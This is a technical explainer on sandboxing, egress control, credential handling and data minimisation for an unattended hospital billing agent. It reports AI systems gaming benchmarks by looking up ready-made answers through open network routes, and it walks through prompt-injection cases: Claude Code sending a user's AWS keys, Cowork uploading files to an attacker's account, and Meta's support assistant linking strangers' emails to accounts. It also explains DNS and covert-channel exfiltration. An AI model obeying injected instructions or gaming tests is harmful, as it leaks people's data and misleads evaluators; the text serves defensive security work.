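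Anthropic uses different isolation patterns for three of its products. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in an ephemeral (temporary) container. Anthropic chose each design by balancing what the agent needs to do against how often the user has to step in. The billing agent has no user present at two in the morning, so it needs a boundary that doesn't depend on a user stepping in.

### Confidential computing

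None of these designs hides the forty accounts from whoever controls the host. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, describes the same problem for AI companies in its *CCC response to UK Gov Secure AI infrastructure CFI*. A cloud provider's hypervisor and administrators can often access these companies' models. The group argues that truly secure AI requires designers to assume that the infrastructure is untrusted.

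Confidential computing uses processor features to keep the host's operator from reading a virtual machine's data. AMD and Intel sell server processors that can encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The processor decrypts the data when the virtual machine uses it, but the hypervisor and the host's administrators should see only encrypted data.

Even with encryption, a dishonest operator could start an altered virtual machine that copies everything it receives. Remote attestation addresses this risk. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of its software, then signs a report containing the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. The hospital releases the key to the patient data only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of the software it approved.

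None of these measures stops an agent from sending data out. In Perot and Chen's demonstration, an agent took a screenshot of a website but couldn't display it in the chat, so it uploaded the picture to a public image-hosting service and replied with the link. The picture showed only gVisor's own website. gVisor had worked correctly, because the agent had permission to use the internet. Encrypted memory would not have prevented the upload either. In an incident during an AISI cybersecurity exercise, the agents likewise stayed inside their virtual machines but had internet access that the testers had deliberately allowed.

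The hardware also has weaknesses. In December 2024, researchers published BadRAM, an attack that used tampered memory modules to defeat protections in AMD's processors, including attestation. AMD responded with a firmware update. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that an attacker could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe traffic between the processor and its memory and extract secret attestation keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors. These keys would let the attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. The attack requires physical access to the server, and both manufacturers consider such attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. Confidential computing therefore offers better protection from an intruder who has taken over the vendor's software than from a dishonest technician in its data centre.

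### Side channels and shared GPUs

Tenants can also learn about each other's data without escaping, because the hardware they share can leak information indirectly, through what is called a side channel. For example, a processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. A program that times its own requests can sometimes infer what another program has been doing.

The Spectre attacks, published in January 2018, made side channels a serious concern for cloud companies. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results but may leave traces in the cache, from which an attacker can work out secret data. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, a Spectre attack that lets code inside a virtual machine read QEMU's memory on the host. It read about 32 bytes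 a second on one AMD processor, which is slow for copying a database, but encryption keys are often only 32 bytes long.

Operators can reduce the risk by updating software and preventing different tenants from using the same processor core at the same time. Firecracker's documentation recommends turning off the feature that lets one core run two programs at once. It also advises against saving memory by merging identical pages, since this can reveal what another tenant has stored. A dedicated host has no other tenants, but it costs more.

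GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, add risks. In January 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from several manufacturers that left data in one type of memory for the next program to read. The firm's researchers used the flaw to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user. The software that connects containers to GPUs can also have flaws. In July 2025, the security firm Wiz described one in NVIDIA's container toolkit, since fixed, that let a malicious container take control of the host.

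gVisor can run programs that use a GPU, and Perot and Chen's demonstration allows them every category of driver function that gVisor supports. A sandbox for patient data should allow only the functions it needs. If its code requires a GPU, the safest arrangement is to give one tenant the whole device and clear its memory before anyone else uses it.

### A design for the billing agent

The billing agent's script should run in a microVM that the vendor creates for the session and destroys afterwards. The host is shared with strangers, and if the script ran in an ordinary container, a single kernel flaw could expose the accounts to them. The script does simple arithmetic on forty rows and runs overnight, so even a start-up time of several seconds would make no practical difference.

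Inside the microVM, the script should still run as an ordinary user, with a read-only file system and no access to host directories. These restrictions have almost no downside and leave an attacker less to exploit. The script doesn't need a GPU, so the hospital should ask for a sandbox without one. It should also ask whether different tenants' code can run on the same processor core at once.

gVisor would be a reasonable alternative if the hospital ran the sandbox on its own server with no other tenants. An escape would still be serious, especially if that server could reach the patient database, but it would not begin with a stranger's code on the same machine.

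Confidential computing would protect the accounts from the sandbox vendor's administrators, but the model provider receives the same forty rows and has to process them in readable form. The hospital would gain more by first reducing what it sends to both companies. If it still has to send identifiable records to the sandbox, confidential computing becomes easier to justify.

The harness should stay outside the microVM, on the hospital's own server. The harness can open the patient database and send instructions to the payment service, so a hostile script in the same microVM might do damage without escaping.

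## Controlling network traffic out of the sandbox

A microVM does not stop the code inside it from sending data out, so the hospital needs a separate control on egress, the network traffic that leaves a sandbox. The usual control is default-deny egress, which blocks every outgoing connection except those to destinations on an allowlist.

The billing agent's script doesn't need any exceptions, because the harness collects the script's result through the sandbox vendor's service. The query to the insurer has to leave the hospital. The harness could use a second sandbox, on the hospital's own server, to run the tool that sends the query, and allow that sandbox to connect only to the insurer's claims site.

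### One request through the proxy

A proxy is a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the programs inside it. AWS's *Securing Egress Architectures with Network Firewall Proxy* (2025) explains how Amazon's cloud business designed one. If the hospital used a similar proxy, the insurer query would go through these steps:

1. The tool connects to the proxy and names the site it wants to reach.
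2. The proxy looks for that name on the allowlist. If the name is missing, the proxy refuses the request and nothing leaves.
3. If the name is there, the proxy looks up the site's numeric address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names.
4. The proxy connects to that address. The tool then sets up an encrypted connection, either with the insurer's site or with the proxy itself. In the second case, the proxy decrypts the request and encrypts it again for the site.
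5. If the proxy has decrypted the request, it checks the contents against further rules before forwarding them. It can check the reply too.
6. The proxy writes a log entry. In examples from the software company Red Hat, an entry gives the program, the destination, the decision and the rule or reason behind it.

The proxy checks the name before looking it up because a lookup can carry data out. OpenShell, an open-source program for sandboxing agents, also checks the address after the lookup. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, it rejects any address inside the organisation's network unless an operator has listed it. Without this check, a badly written rule could let the agent reach an internal database or the service that gives cloud machines their credentials.

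When a sandbox refuses a network request, it should do so quickly and give the reason. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes sandboxes for training agents, returns an error with the reason, so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. OpenShell can also let the agent propose a new rule for a person to approve. It has a mode that approves low-risk rules automatically, but this is of little use for the billing agent, which rarely needs new destinations. If the agent requests one overnight, the hospital should keep it blocked and find out why the agent requested it.

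### Closing every other route

A proxy can only control traffic that reaches it. Programs usually find the proxy through a setting inside the sandbox, which the agent can change. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), also about training agents, calls such settings "connectivity, not containment". Some programs ignore them. Anthropic's deployment guide gives the example of a standard function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript. AWS's proxy also can't apply its rules to traffic that goes straight to the gateway behind it.

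The network must therefore block every route except the one through the proxy. OpenShell gives the sandbox a separate view of the network in which it can reach only the proxy. Anthropic also describes a microVM with no external network connection, only a direct channel to a proxy on the host. In either design, a program that ignores the proxy settings fails to connect.

Agents use open routes even when nobody attacks them. *Arctic-SWE* reports that the coding company Cursor blocked access to the internet and to each project's stored history, both of which held ready-made answers to programming tasks. One model's score on the coding test SWE-bench Pro then fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model from 74.7% to 54.0%. The figures don't separate the effects of the two sources, but they suggest that a good part of the original scores came from looking up answers.

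### Filtering by address, domain name or request

| Filter | What it checks | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The destination's numeric address and port | Traffic to another site at the same address |
| Domain name | The name of the site | Any data sent to an allowed site, and some connections under a false name |
| Inspected request | The action, the path within the site and sometimes the content | Data hidden in a permitted request |

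Filtering by address works well for a machine whose address never changes, such as the hospital's own database server, but badly for outside services because, as Podala Narasimha points out, their addresses change. Broad address rules can also permit more than they seem to. One NVIDIA preset for personal use allows connections on the two standard web ports to any site whose address is in a permitted range, even if the traffic isn't web traffic.

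A domain-name filter still works when a site's address changes, but it may have to trust the name that the program gives. In domain fronting, a program names an allowed site while the encrypted request inside is for a different site served by the same infrastructure. Some filters read the name from passing traffic, where earlier versions of web encryption left it readable, but *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard that lets programs encrypt it.

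An inspecting proxy avoids both problems by decrypting the request. It could let the billing tool submit a claim query to the insurer's site but not upload a file. The tool must trust a certificate that the proxy issues in place of the site's own, and inspection fails with sites that require the tool's own certificate. The proxy can also read any patient data in the request, so the hospital has to protect the proxy and its logs as carefully as the database.

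Traffic inspection may not block anything until someone turns blocking on. OpenShell's request rules start in "audit" mode, which logs violations but still forwards the traffic. NVIDIA recommends using this mode to learn what an agent normally does, then switching to "enforce" once the rules are right. If a hospital forgot to switch, OpenShell would log a request that leaked patient data in violation of the rules but would not stop it.

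Read-only rules can also fail to stop leaks. NVIDIA's introductory example lets a program fetch information from GitHub, a code-sharing site, but not change anything there. The program can still send data out by putting it in the address of a page it requests, as in the image leak that Willison described. A rule for patient data should therefore specify the exact paths and values that a request may contain.

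### Allowed services that strangers also use

Docker warns that putting a broad domain such as github.com on an allowlist permits access to everything on it, including pages that strangers control. An injected instruction could tell the agent to post the forty accounts to an attacker's GitHub page, and a domain-name filter would allow the connection because github.com is on the list.

The insurer's site could have the same weakness. If clinics across the country use it to exchange messages, an attacker with a clinic account could receive one from the billing agent. The proxy would have to check both the sending account and the recipient. A query form that accepts only a claim number and a reason code would be safer still, because it leaves little room for a patient's details.

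Allowed services can also bring in unwanted material. In some of *Avalon-M1*'s programming tasks, the sandbox could reach a public library of Go software. The library included later versions of the project the agent was supposed to repair, so the agent could download a version in which the problem was already fixed.

Cloud storage needs its own rule because a provider's customers often share one domain. Suppose the hospital keeps its insurers' PDFs with a cloud company and allows the agent to reach the storage service. An attacker can rent space from the same company, and the agent can copy files there without leaving the allowed domain. The rule should allow access only to the hospital's own storage area and account. Podala Narasimha also mentions Google's VPC Service Controls, which limit where data can flow between Google's services even if the agent has valid credentials.

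### Name lookups

DNS can carry data out of a sandbox that has no other connection to the internet. Suppose a program in a hospital's sandbox looks up a name that contains patient data, under a domain that an attacker owns. The hospital's DNS server doesn't have the address, so the query is forwarded until it reaches the attacker's server, where the attacker can read the data. AWS's *Using DNS Firewall to filter outbound DNS traffic* describes preventing such leaks as one of the product's main uses.

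DNS lookups are easy to overlook as a route out of the sandbox. Podala Narasimha's sample policy for agents limits connections to one outside service, the model provider, but still lets the agent look up any domain name. Researchers have also found flaws in the network controls of sandboxes from AWS and Vercel.

The simplest remedy is to block the sandbox's access to DNS and have the proxy look up each name after checking it. If programs in the sandbox must look up names themselves, the DNS server needs its own allowlist. AWS's *How Resolver DNS Firewall works* describes such lists, along with rules that detect data hidden in lookups. Detection is weaker than an allowlist because an attacker can avoid notice by sending less data at a time.

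### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have worried about these leaks for more than fifty years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it didn't pass the data to the program's owner. The hospital has the same problem, but an attacker's letter can also change what the program tries to do.

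Lampson sorted leak routes into three categories. Storage channels include files that the program writes and someone else reads later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill whose amount secretly encodes data. The billing agent's refund proposals could encode data in the same way. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. For example, a program could alternate between heavy and light use of the processor while another program on the same machine measures the resulting changes in speed.

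Complete isolation would close all of these, but Lampson considered it impractical because a program needs help from the operating system, and even that help can leak information. According to Purdue University lecture slides, Lipner replied in 1975 that computer designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little effect on performance, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably. Lampson had already suggested limiting how much a covert channel can carry, a less demanding option for customers who could accept some leakage.

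Lampson also noticed that leaks are harder to discover than errors. If the billing agent leaks an account, the hospital's copy doesn't change, so there is no wrong figure to serve as evidence, as there would be if the agent had miscalculated a refund.

### How much a slow leak can carry

The Orange Book, a 1985 US Department of Defense security standard, sets numerical thresholds for Lampson's suggestion. It calls a covert channel "high" bandwidth if it carries more than 100 bits per second, about the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It treats less than 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that can exceed 0.1 bits per second.

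Even these low rates add up over time. At 10 bits per second, 36,000 bits could leave in an hour, enough for about 22 patient records of 200 bytes (1,600 bits) each. The table gives the time needed to send all forty accounts at 200 bytes each, a 256-bit encryption key, and a nine-digit Social Security number, which needs about 30 bits.

| Rate | Forty accounts | Encryption key | Social Security number |
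|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 11 minutes | 3 seconds | Under a second |
| 10 bits per second | 1 hour 47 minutes | 26 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | 18 hours | 4 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 1 bit every ten seconds | 7 days | 43 minutes | 5 minutes |

Real covert channels are noisy, so an attacker would need extra time to correct errors. The attacker also needs a way to observe the signal, such as a program on the same host. DNS is much easier to use. One lookup per second, each carrying 100 bytes of data, transmits 800 bits per second, which is eight times the Orange Book's "high" threshold. At that rate, the data from the forty accounts would be out in 80 seconds.

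Limits on volume and session length therefore protect a large database much better than a small secret. If the hospital ended each session after ten minutes, a channel of 1 bit per second could carry less than half of one patient record but more than two encryption keys. Keeping a key out of the sandbox is the only dependable way to protect it.

### Red Hat's test of two layers

Few researchers have tested egress controls on agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists one paper under that heading. *AgentBay* (2025) reports a small test in which a hidden script in a web page tried to send access tokens to an outside server. The script succeeded on an unprotected machine, while a sandbox with default-deny egress blocked it.

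In a more informative experiment in July, Red Hat (2026) tested a microVM and an egress policy separately and together, using the same coding agent in three configurations. The first ran in a Kata microVM with no egress policy. The second ran in an ordinary container under OpenShell, whose policy allowed connections only to the agent's model. The third ran OpenShell inside a Kata microVM.

The first attack imitated a prompt injection hidden in a proposed code change. It read the agent's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys, and tried to send them to a server the team had set up to record incoming data. With the microVM alone, the server received all the variables. In both configurations with OpenShell, the proxy refused the connection and the server received nothing.

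The second attack used Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw made public in 2026. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory, and containers started from the same software image can share those copies. Copy Fail lets an ordinary program change the in-memory copy of a file it only has permission to read. Red Hat's team used it to alter a harmless marker file, then started a fresh container on the same machine to see whether the change appeared there. The team cleared the shared copies between tests to keep one result from affecting the next.

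| Configuration | Secrets sent to an unlisted server | Change spread to another container |
|---|---|---|
| Kata microVM only | Yes | No |
| OpenShell only | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No |

OpenShell didn't stop the second attack because its file restrictions, system-call filter and proxy all depend on the host's kernel working correctly. Kata stopped the attack completely because the microVM had no access to the host's copies of the files.

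The team ran both attacks directly, without asking the model to do anything. This is a fair test of the controls, because it assumes that the prompt injection has already worked, but it doesn't measure how often a model would obey one. Red Hat also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the Kata-based product and in September began offering OpenShell as a preview in its AI platform. The team did publish its scripts and configurations, so others can repeat the experiment.

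Red Hat describes the second configuration as "host compromised", but the team changed four bytes in a marker file and did not take over the machine. The same method could alter a program that another container was about to run, though a patched kernel would have removed that risk. The first attack used a destination that was clearly not on the allowed list. The team did not try to send the secrets through an allowed service, a name lookup or a covert channel, and a hospital would need to test all three.

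In the combined configuration, the OpenShell proxy still runs inside the microVM and shares a kernel with the agent, so an attacker who took over that kernel could disable the proxy without escaping to the host. *Airlock* (2026) addresses this by putting the network policy in a second virtual machine, which handles all of the agent's traffic and keeps working if the first is compromised. Both machines use confidential computing, so the host cannot interfere either. The design slowed small network messages by less than 15% but cut the maximum transfer speed by half or more. That would hardly matter for a short query to an insurer, so the hospital can run its proxy on a separate machine from the tool that the proxy controls.

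## Keeping credentials and database access out of the agent's reach

Suppose the hospital has 600,000 patient accounts and gives the billing agent a database password that opens every account. Even if nothing escapes from the microVM and the proxy blocks every unknown address, the agent can read all of them in a session that needs only forty. An injected instruction could make it copy any account into a query to an insurer. If the password leaks, anyone who can reach the database can keep using it after the sandbox is gone.

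An agent may leak credentials if a prompt tells it to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's AWS keys to an outside server, alongside ordinary setup steps. Claude Code sent the keys in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences detected nothing abnormal because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions in the agent's environment could have stopped the leak, by blocking the connection and keeping the keys where the agent couldn't read them.

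Developers often put keys where the agent can easily access them. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys in unencrypted environment variables.

### How a credential proxy works

A credential proxy is a service outside the sandbox that adds the password or key to an approved request, so the agent never holds it. It can be the same program that filters egress. For the billing agent, a database lookup would go through these steps:

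1. The agent asks for an account by its number. The harness passes the request to the proxy without a password.
2. The proxy checks which session sent the request and whether a rule permits this action on this database. If no rule does, it refuses.
3. The proxy fetches the password from a separate store and adds it to the request.
4. The proxy forwards the request to the database and returns only the answer.
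5. The proxy logs the session, the request and the decision, but not the password.

Anthropic uses a similar design for Claude Tag, an agent that works in the chat service Slack. The proxy adds a credential only to requests that match that credential's rule, and sends other requests to allowlisted destinations without one. An administrator can restrict a credential to one host, one part of a site or read-only requests.

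A proxy has to decrypt an encrypted web request before it can add a key. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes an alternative in which the agent calls a custom tool and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. This suits the billing agent, whose tools already run through the harness on the hospital's server.

The proxy should also reject any key that the agent supplies. Outside researchers showed Anthropic that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's service. Cowork, the company's desktop agent, followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The egress filter allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

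### What a hijacked agent can still do

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a credential proxy made by the researchers' own company, Corvic AI. Code in the sandbox called GitHub under an authenticated account, but the team found no key in the environment variables or the file locations it searched. The code also called three websites that send back whatever they receive, and none returned a key. All 16 checks gave the expected result. The successful GitHub call is important because a sandbox with no working connections would also have leaked nothing. But the test was small, and it did not cover redirects or a compromised destination.

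A hijacked agent can still make any request that the proxy permits. Kenney and colleagues gave each of eight threats a score out of 25, before and after adding the proxy. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the team's judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because a key that can change records can still change them when a proxy holds it. The log may not reveal the misuse either, because, as Anthropic points out, it shows only a successful, authorised call.

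The proxy prevents an attacker from taking the key and using it elsewhere, and the hospital can end the access by closing the session. But the proxy is a valuable target because it can use every key. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that in March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that can add credentials to agents' requests. The hospital should therefore patch its proxy promptly and give it only the keys that the billing agent needs.

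### Tokens that expire

A token is a string that a service accepts in place of a password. Its issuer can limit which actions it allows and how long it lasts. If a token covers one patient's account for ten minutes, a thief can read only that account for ten minutes at most, whereas a stolen password to the whole database works until someone notices and changes it.

Cowork's virtual machine receives a new token with reduced permissions for each session. Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own access.

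Long tasks make this harder. Programs often hold a refresh token, which lets them obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. A thief who steals a refresh token may keep access for much longer. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, covers how programs request refresh tokens. Under that version, a program that asks for extra permissions should keep requesting its earlier ones, so a long task can accumulate permissions. The hospital should keep refresh tokens in the proxy and start every session with only the minimum permissions.

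Researchers have proposed credentials that are harder to steal. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes giving the agent permission for one narrow action, tied to its session so that an attacker could not reuse it. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping keys in hardware and having a person sign a statement of what the agent may do.

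### Permissions for health records

Many hospitals make records available to other programs through FHIR, a standard format for health data from the standards organisation HL7. HL7's *SMART App Launch* defines the permissions, or scopes, that a program can request. For example, the scope `patient/Observation.rs` lets a program read (`r`) and search (`s`) one patient's observations, such as blood pressure readings. Other letters let it create, update or delete records.

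The first word of the scope determines whose records the program can reach. `patient` limits the program to a single patient's records, while `user` lets it reach whatever the person using it may see. The billing agent runs with nobody present, so it would need `system`, which covers every patient that the server's policy for that program allows. HL7 leaves this policy to whoever runs the server. A request for `system/Account.rs` would not give the agent access to clinical notes, but the hospital would still have to restrict which accounts the agent could read.

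An asterisk in place of the record type covers every type, including those the server adds later, such as genetic data. HL7 advises against using it merely for convenience. Since version 2, a scope can also include a filter, for example to allow only laboratory results. But HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* warns that the filter allows every matching record, even if it also belongs to other categories.

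Narrow permissions can also cause errors. A server may report a successful search while leaving out records that the program isn't allowed to see. The billing agent could then mistake a hidden payment for a missing one and send the insurer a pointless query. The hospital should test both that the agent can read everything it needs and that it can't read anything else.

The draft *SMART Permission Tickets* would let a trusted organisation sign a ticket that narrows a program's access. The server would check the program's identity, the signature and whether the ticket belongs to that program. These tickets could help an unattended agent that needs only certain patients' records, but in April *Proposal 001* (Mandel, 2026) still suggested changes to the basic procedure.

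### Row and column limits in the database

If the billing agent uses an ordinary database, the database can enforce similar limits. Row-level security adds a condition to every query from a particular login. A hospital program could list the accounts with new payments in a table that the agent can't change, and the database would return only accounts on that list. If a hijacked agent queried all 600,000 accounts, it would get only the forty on the list.

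Column permissions limit which details the agent can see in those rows. The agent might be allowed to read treatment dates, procedure codes and balances, but a query for Social Security numbers would fail. Its login should also be read-only, because the agent proposes refunds through the payment service and doesn't need to change accounts.

In a PostgreSQL database, a table's owner normally bypasses its row-level security rules, so the agent needs a login that doesn't own the table. Some of these rules also depend on a setting that names the current user, and code that can send any query may be able to change that setting. The proxy should therefore offer a few fixed queries and let the agent supply only an account number.

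Row limits cap the damage from each session, but a lasting compromise can do more damage over many sessions. An injection that worked every night for a month could expose about 1,200 accounts.

### Credentials from the cloud metadata service

A program on a rented cloud machine may be able to obtain credentials that nobody put in the sandbox. Cloud companies run a metadata service at a fixed internal address, where programs can look up details about their machine. The service also issues temporary keys for the machine's role, which is the set of permissions the operator assigned to it. A hostile script that can reach the service can request those keys, even if the hospital keeps all its passwords in a proxy. The damage depends on the role, and some default roles, including one from AWS, grant broad permissions.

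The sandbox should block the metadata address completely. Claude Tag blocks it even if an administrator allows connections to every public site. In Kenney and colleagues' test, requests to the AWS and Google metadata services timed out after six seconds, so the code couldn't reach them during the test, but the test didn't show why.

Podala Narasimha adds a monitoring program that kills any sandboxed process that tries to open the files where cloud or cluster credentials would normally be. He also recommends that the team running the platform control the link between an agent and its cloud role, because an agent that can edit its own settings might otherwise give itself more permissions.

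### When the agent has more rights than the user

If a clerk in the orthopaedics department may see only that department's accounts but the billing agent can see every department's, the clerk can ask the agent about a patient and get records that the database would not show the clerk directly.

This is called the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) traces the name to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a system directory that also held the company's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

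In 2026, hackers exploited a similar gap in Meta's AI support assistant for Instagram. They asked the assistant to link their own email addresses to other people's accounts, then reset the passwords. Gizmodo reports that the breach began on 17 April and that Meta discovered it on 31 May. Meta said 20,225 people were affected, although some of the password resets may have come from the real owners, according to SecurityWeek. Meta said that the assistant had worked as intended, but that a bug in separate code meant nothing checked whether the email address belonged to the account. The attack failed on accounts that had two-factor authentication turned on.

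Hiding credentials does not stop an agent from leaking data. When Pirch and colleagues attacked four agents, three resisted attempts to collect their stored credentials, but all four gave one user's data to another.

Shared accounts create the same risk by design. In a Slack channel, Claude Tag uses its own service accounts, and anyone in the channel can ask it to use them. Anthropic advises administrators to limit a sensitive credential to one private channel. A hospital should go further and keep patient records out of any channel whose members have different rights to those records.

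Podala Narasimha proposes exchanging the user's login token for a narrower one that identifies both the user and the agent. The service holding the data then allows only what both are permitted to do. For the clerk's question, the agent could read only orthopaedics accounts. At night no user is involved, so the agent's own permissions have to be narrow enough to limit access on their own.

### The billing agent's permissions

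The harness and the proxy would hold all the credentials, and each session's access would end with the session.

| Resource | What the agent may do | What it may not do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient database | Read selected columns for the night's forty accounts | Read other accounts or change anything | Row and column rules, read-only login |
| Insurers' PDFs and patients' letters | Read new files | Open other folders, change or delete files | The file store |
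| Insurer's claims site | Send a claim number and a reason code | Upload files or write to other users | Credential proxy |
| Payment service | Propose a refund | Send money | The payment service, which also limits amounts |
| Cloud metadata service | Nothing | Obtain keys for the machine's role | Network block |

### Nine agents at a healthcare company

Maiti gives a rare account of how a healthcare technology company stored its agents' credentials. On 11 March 2026, an AI agent built for security audits searched the machines of the company's nine agents and found four high-severity problems on three of them. One machine had 12 keys in a file that its command shell loads at start-up, including keys to GitHub and to the AWS service that runs the company's models. That machine and a second one each kept credentials in a file that any program on the machine could read. A third machine had an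 exposed AWS key.

The audit agent fixed all four problems that day, but less serious ones, involving credentials scattered across working files, remained open. The agent was itself a risk because it could log in to all nine machines. Maiti suggests using conventional scanners instead, or separating the system that finds problems from the one that fixes them.

Maiti's proposed design has four layers: gVisor, a credential proxy beside each agent, an egress allowlist, and prompt rules that label untrusted text. The Kubernetes version with all four layers was still a migration target, although the paper's abstract presents the design as deployed. The newest machine image, from 9 March, stored credentials in files with restricted permissions, filtered name lookups and did not use gVisor. The company's 90 days of experience therefore provide no evidence of how well the full design works.

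Maiti also compares the design with the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, claiming in the abstract that it covers all eleven but in the conclusion that it covers nine. Both numbers come from a mapping on paper, not from attacks on a working system. One of the nine is a case in which agents helped each other solve a problem, which needs no defence, so by Maiti's own mapping the design addresses eight harmful patterns directly and one more in part.

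The mapping does not assign the credential proxy to any of the eleven cases. For the agent that disclosed 124 email records, Maiti relies on the egress allowlist and the labels on untrusted text. The allowlist would probably not have helped, because the agent sent the records through a channel it used for its normal work. The labels work only if the model follows them. None of the four layers limits what a database returns, although Maiti warns elsewhere that without row and column limits, a manipulated agent could return unrestricted patient data. A hospital that copied this design would have to add those limits itself.

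## Limiting the records that enter, leave and remain

The patient who is owed $80 has one record in the hospital's database. By the end of the night, parts of it may also be in the harness's message list, in the sandbox's memory, on the vendor's disk, on the model provider's servers and in several logs. Any of these copies can leak, so the hospital should give each system only the data it needs.

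Suppose a hospital's AI agent runs a script to find refunds owed on forty patient accounts. Each record might have sixty fields, including an address, a date of birth and a diagnosis, but the script needs only four: an account reference, the amount billed, the insurer's payment and the patient's payment. If those amounts are $1,240, $1,120 and $200, the refund is $80. One fixed database query can supply the four fields for all forty accounts. If an insurer's figure looks wrong, another query can add the claim number and procedure code for that account alone. Limiting the fields this way also helps the hospital meet HIPAA's minimum necessary standard.

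### Tokens in place of identifiers

The harness can replace the real account number with a random code, called a token (unrelated to the access tokens that programs log in with), and keep the list that links tokens to accounts. When the agent proposes a refund for a token, the harness looks up the account and passes the proposal to the payment service. Neither the model nor the script needs the patient's name. If the harness issues new tokens every night, nobody can use them to join one night's data to the next.

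The token has to be random. Some programmers instead compute it from the identifier with a hash function, which leaves Social Security numbers open to guessing. Nobody can directly reverse a hash, but an ordinary computer can hash every possible nine-digit number (at most a billion) in minutes and look for a match. HHS therefore treats a hash made without a secret key as an identifier. It also doesn't accept a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number as substitutes.

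### HIPAA's two routes to de-identification

HIPAA's Privacy Rule no longer restricts health data once an organisation has de-identified it by one of two methods. Safe Harbor requires the removal of 18 types of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names, and places smaller than a state (the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in that area)
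- all parts of dates except the year, and exact ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- fingerprints and other biometrics, and full-face photographs
- "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code"

The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. A record that gives a patient's occupation as former president of the state university fails this test, even with the name removed.

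In expert determination, a qualified person analyses the data and documents why the risk of identification is "very small". HHS sets no numerical threshold for that risk, but Ontario's privacy commissioner has used 0.09, or about one in eleven, according to *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026). A common technique, k-anonymity, removes or blurs details until each record matches at least *k* people on the features a recipient could know. Some experts put a time limit on their certification because new public data can make old records easier to identify.

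The four-field row might qualify for Safe Harbor, although the time of the session reveals roughly when the insurer paid. If the agent needs a claim number or a treatment date, adding it makes the row PHI again, so the hospital still needs its business associate agreements.

### How anonymous records lead back to people

Re-identification usually works by linkage. Someone finds a combination of details that is unique to one record, then finds the same combination in a source that includes names, such as a voter list or news report. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04%. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 study that used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to Washington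 State hospital records without names or addresses.

AI agents have made it easier to re-identify people from anonymised records. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to specific publications. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested 15 model configurations on 822 invented interviews based on facts about real people. The best identified the person in 47 to 48% of the interviews. Masking names and other named entities did little to stop the attacks. In a sample of the interviews that attackers could identify, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% after masking. The people in *AgentDoxx* had all posted links to their own web pages on Reddit, so they were much easier to find than most patients.

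For real hospital notes, the measured risk is far lower. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, trained a small language model to predict patients' sex, neighbourhood, insurance type and other details from redacted notes, then matched the predictions against the hospital's patient database. The chance of picking the right patient was at most 0.34%, about 37 times the chance with the best simple guess. This attack requires the full patient list, which an outsider would rarely have, but the model was of a type from 2018, and a stronger one might do better.

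HHS says that knowing about re-identification studies doesn't by itself give a hospital "actual knowledge" that someone could identify its patients. A data set can therefore satisfy Safe Harbor even if an agent with web search could link some of its records to names.

### What automatic redaction misses

The billing agent's rows are easy to clean because every identifier has its own column. The dispute letters are much harder. A patient might write that the scan took place the morning after her husband, the fire chief, appeared on the local news. Those details could identify her, but a program that looks for names, numbers and dates would find nothing to remove.

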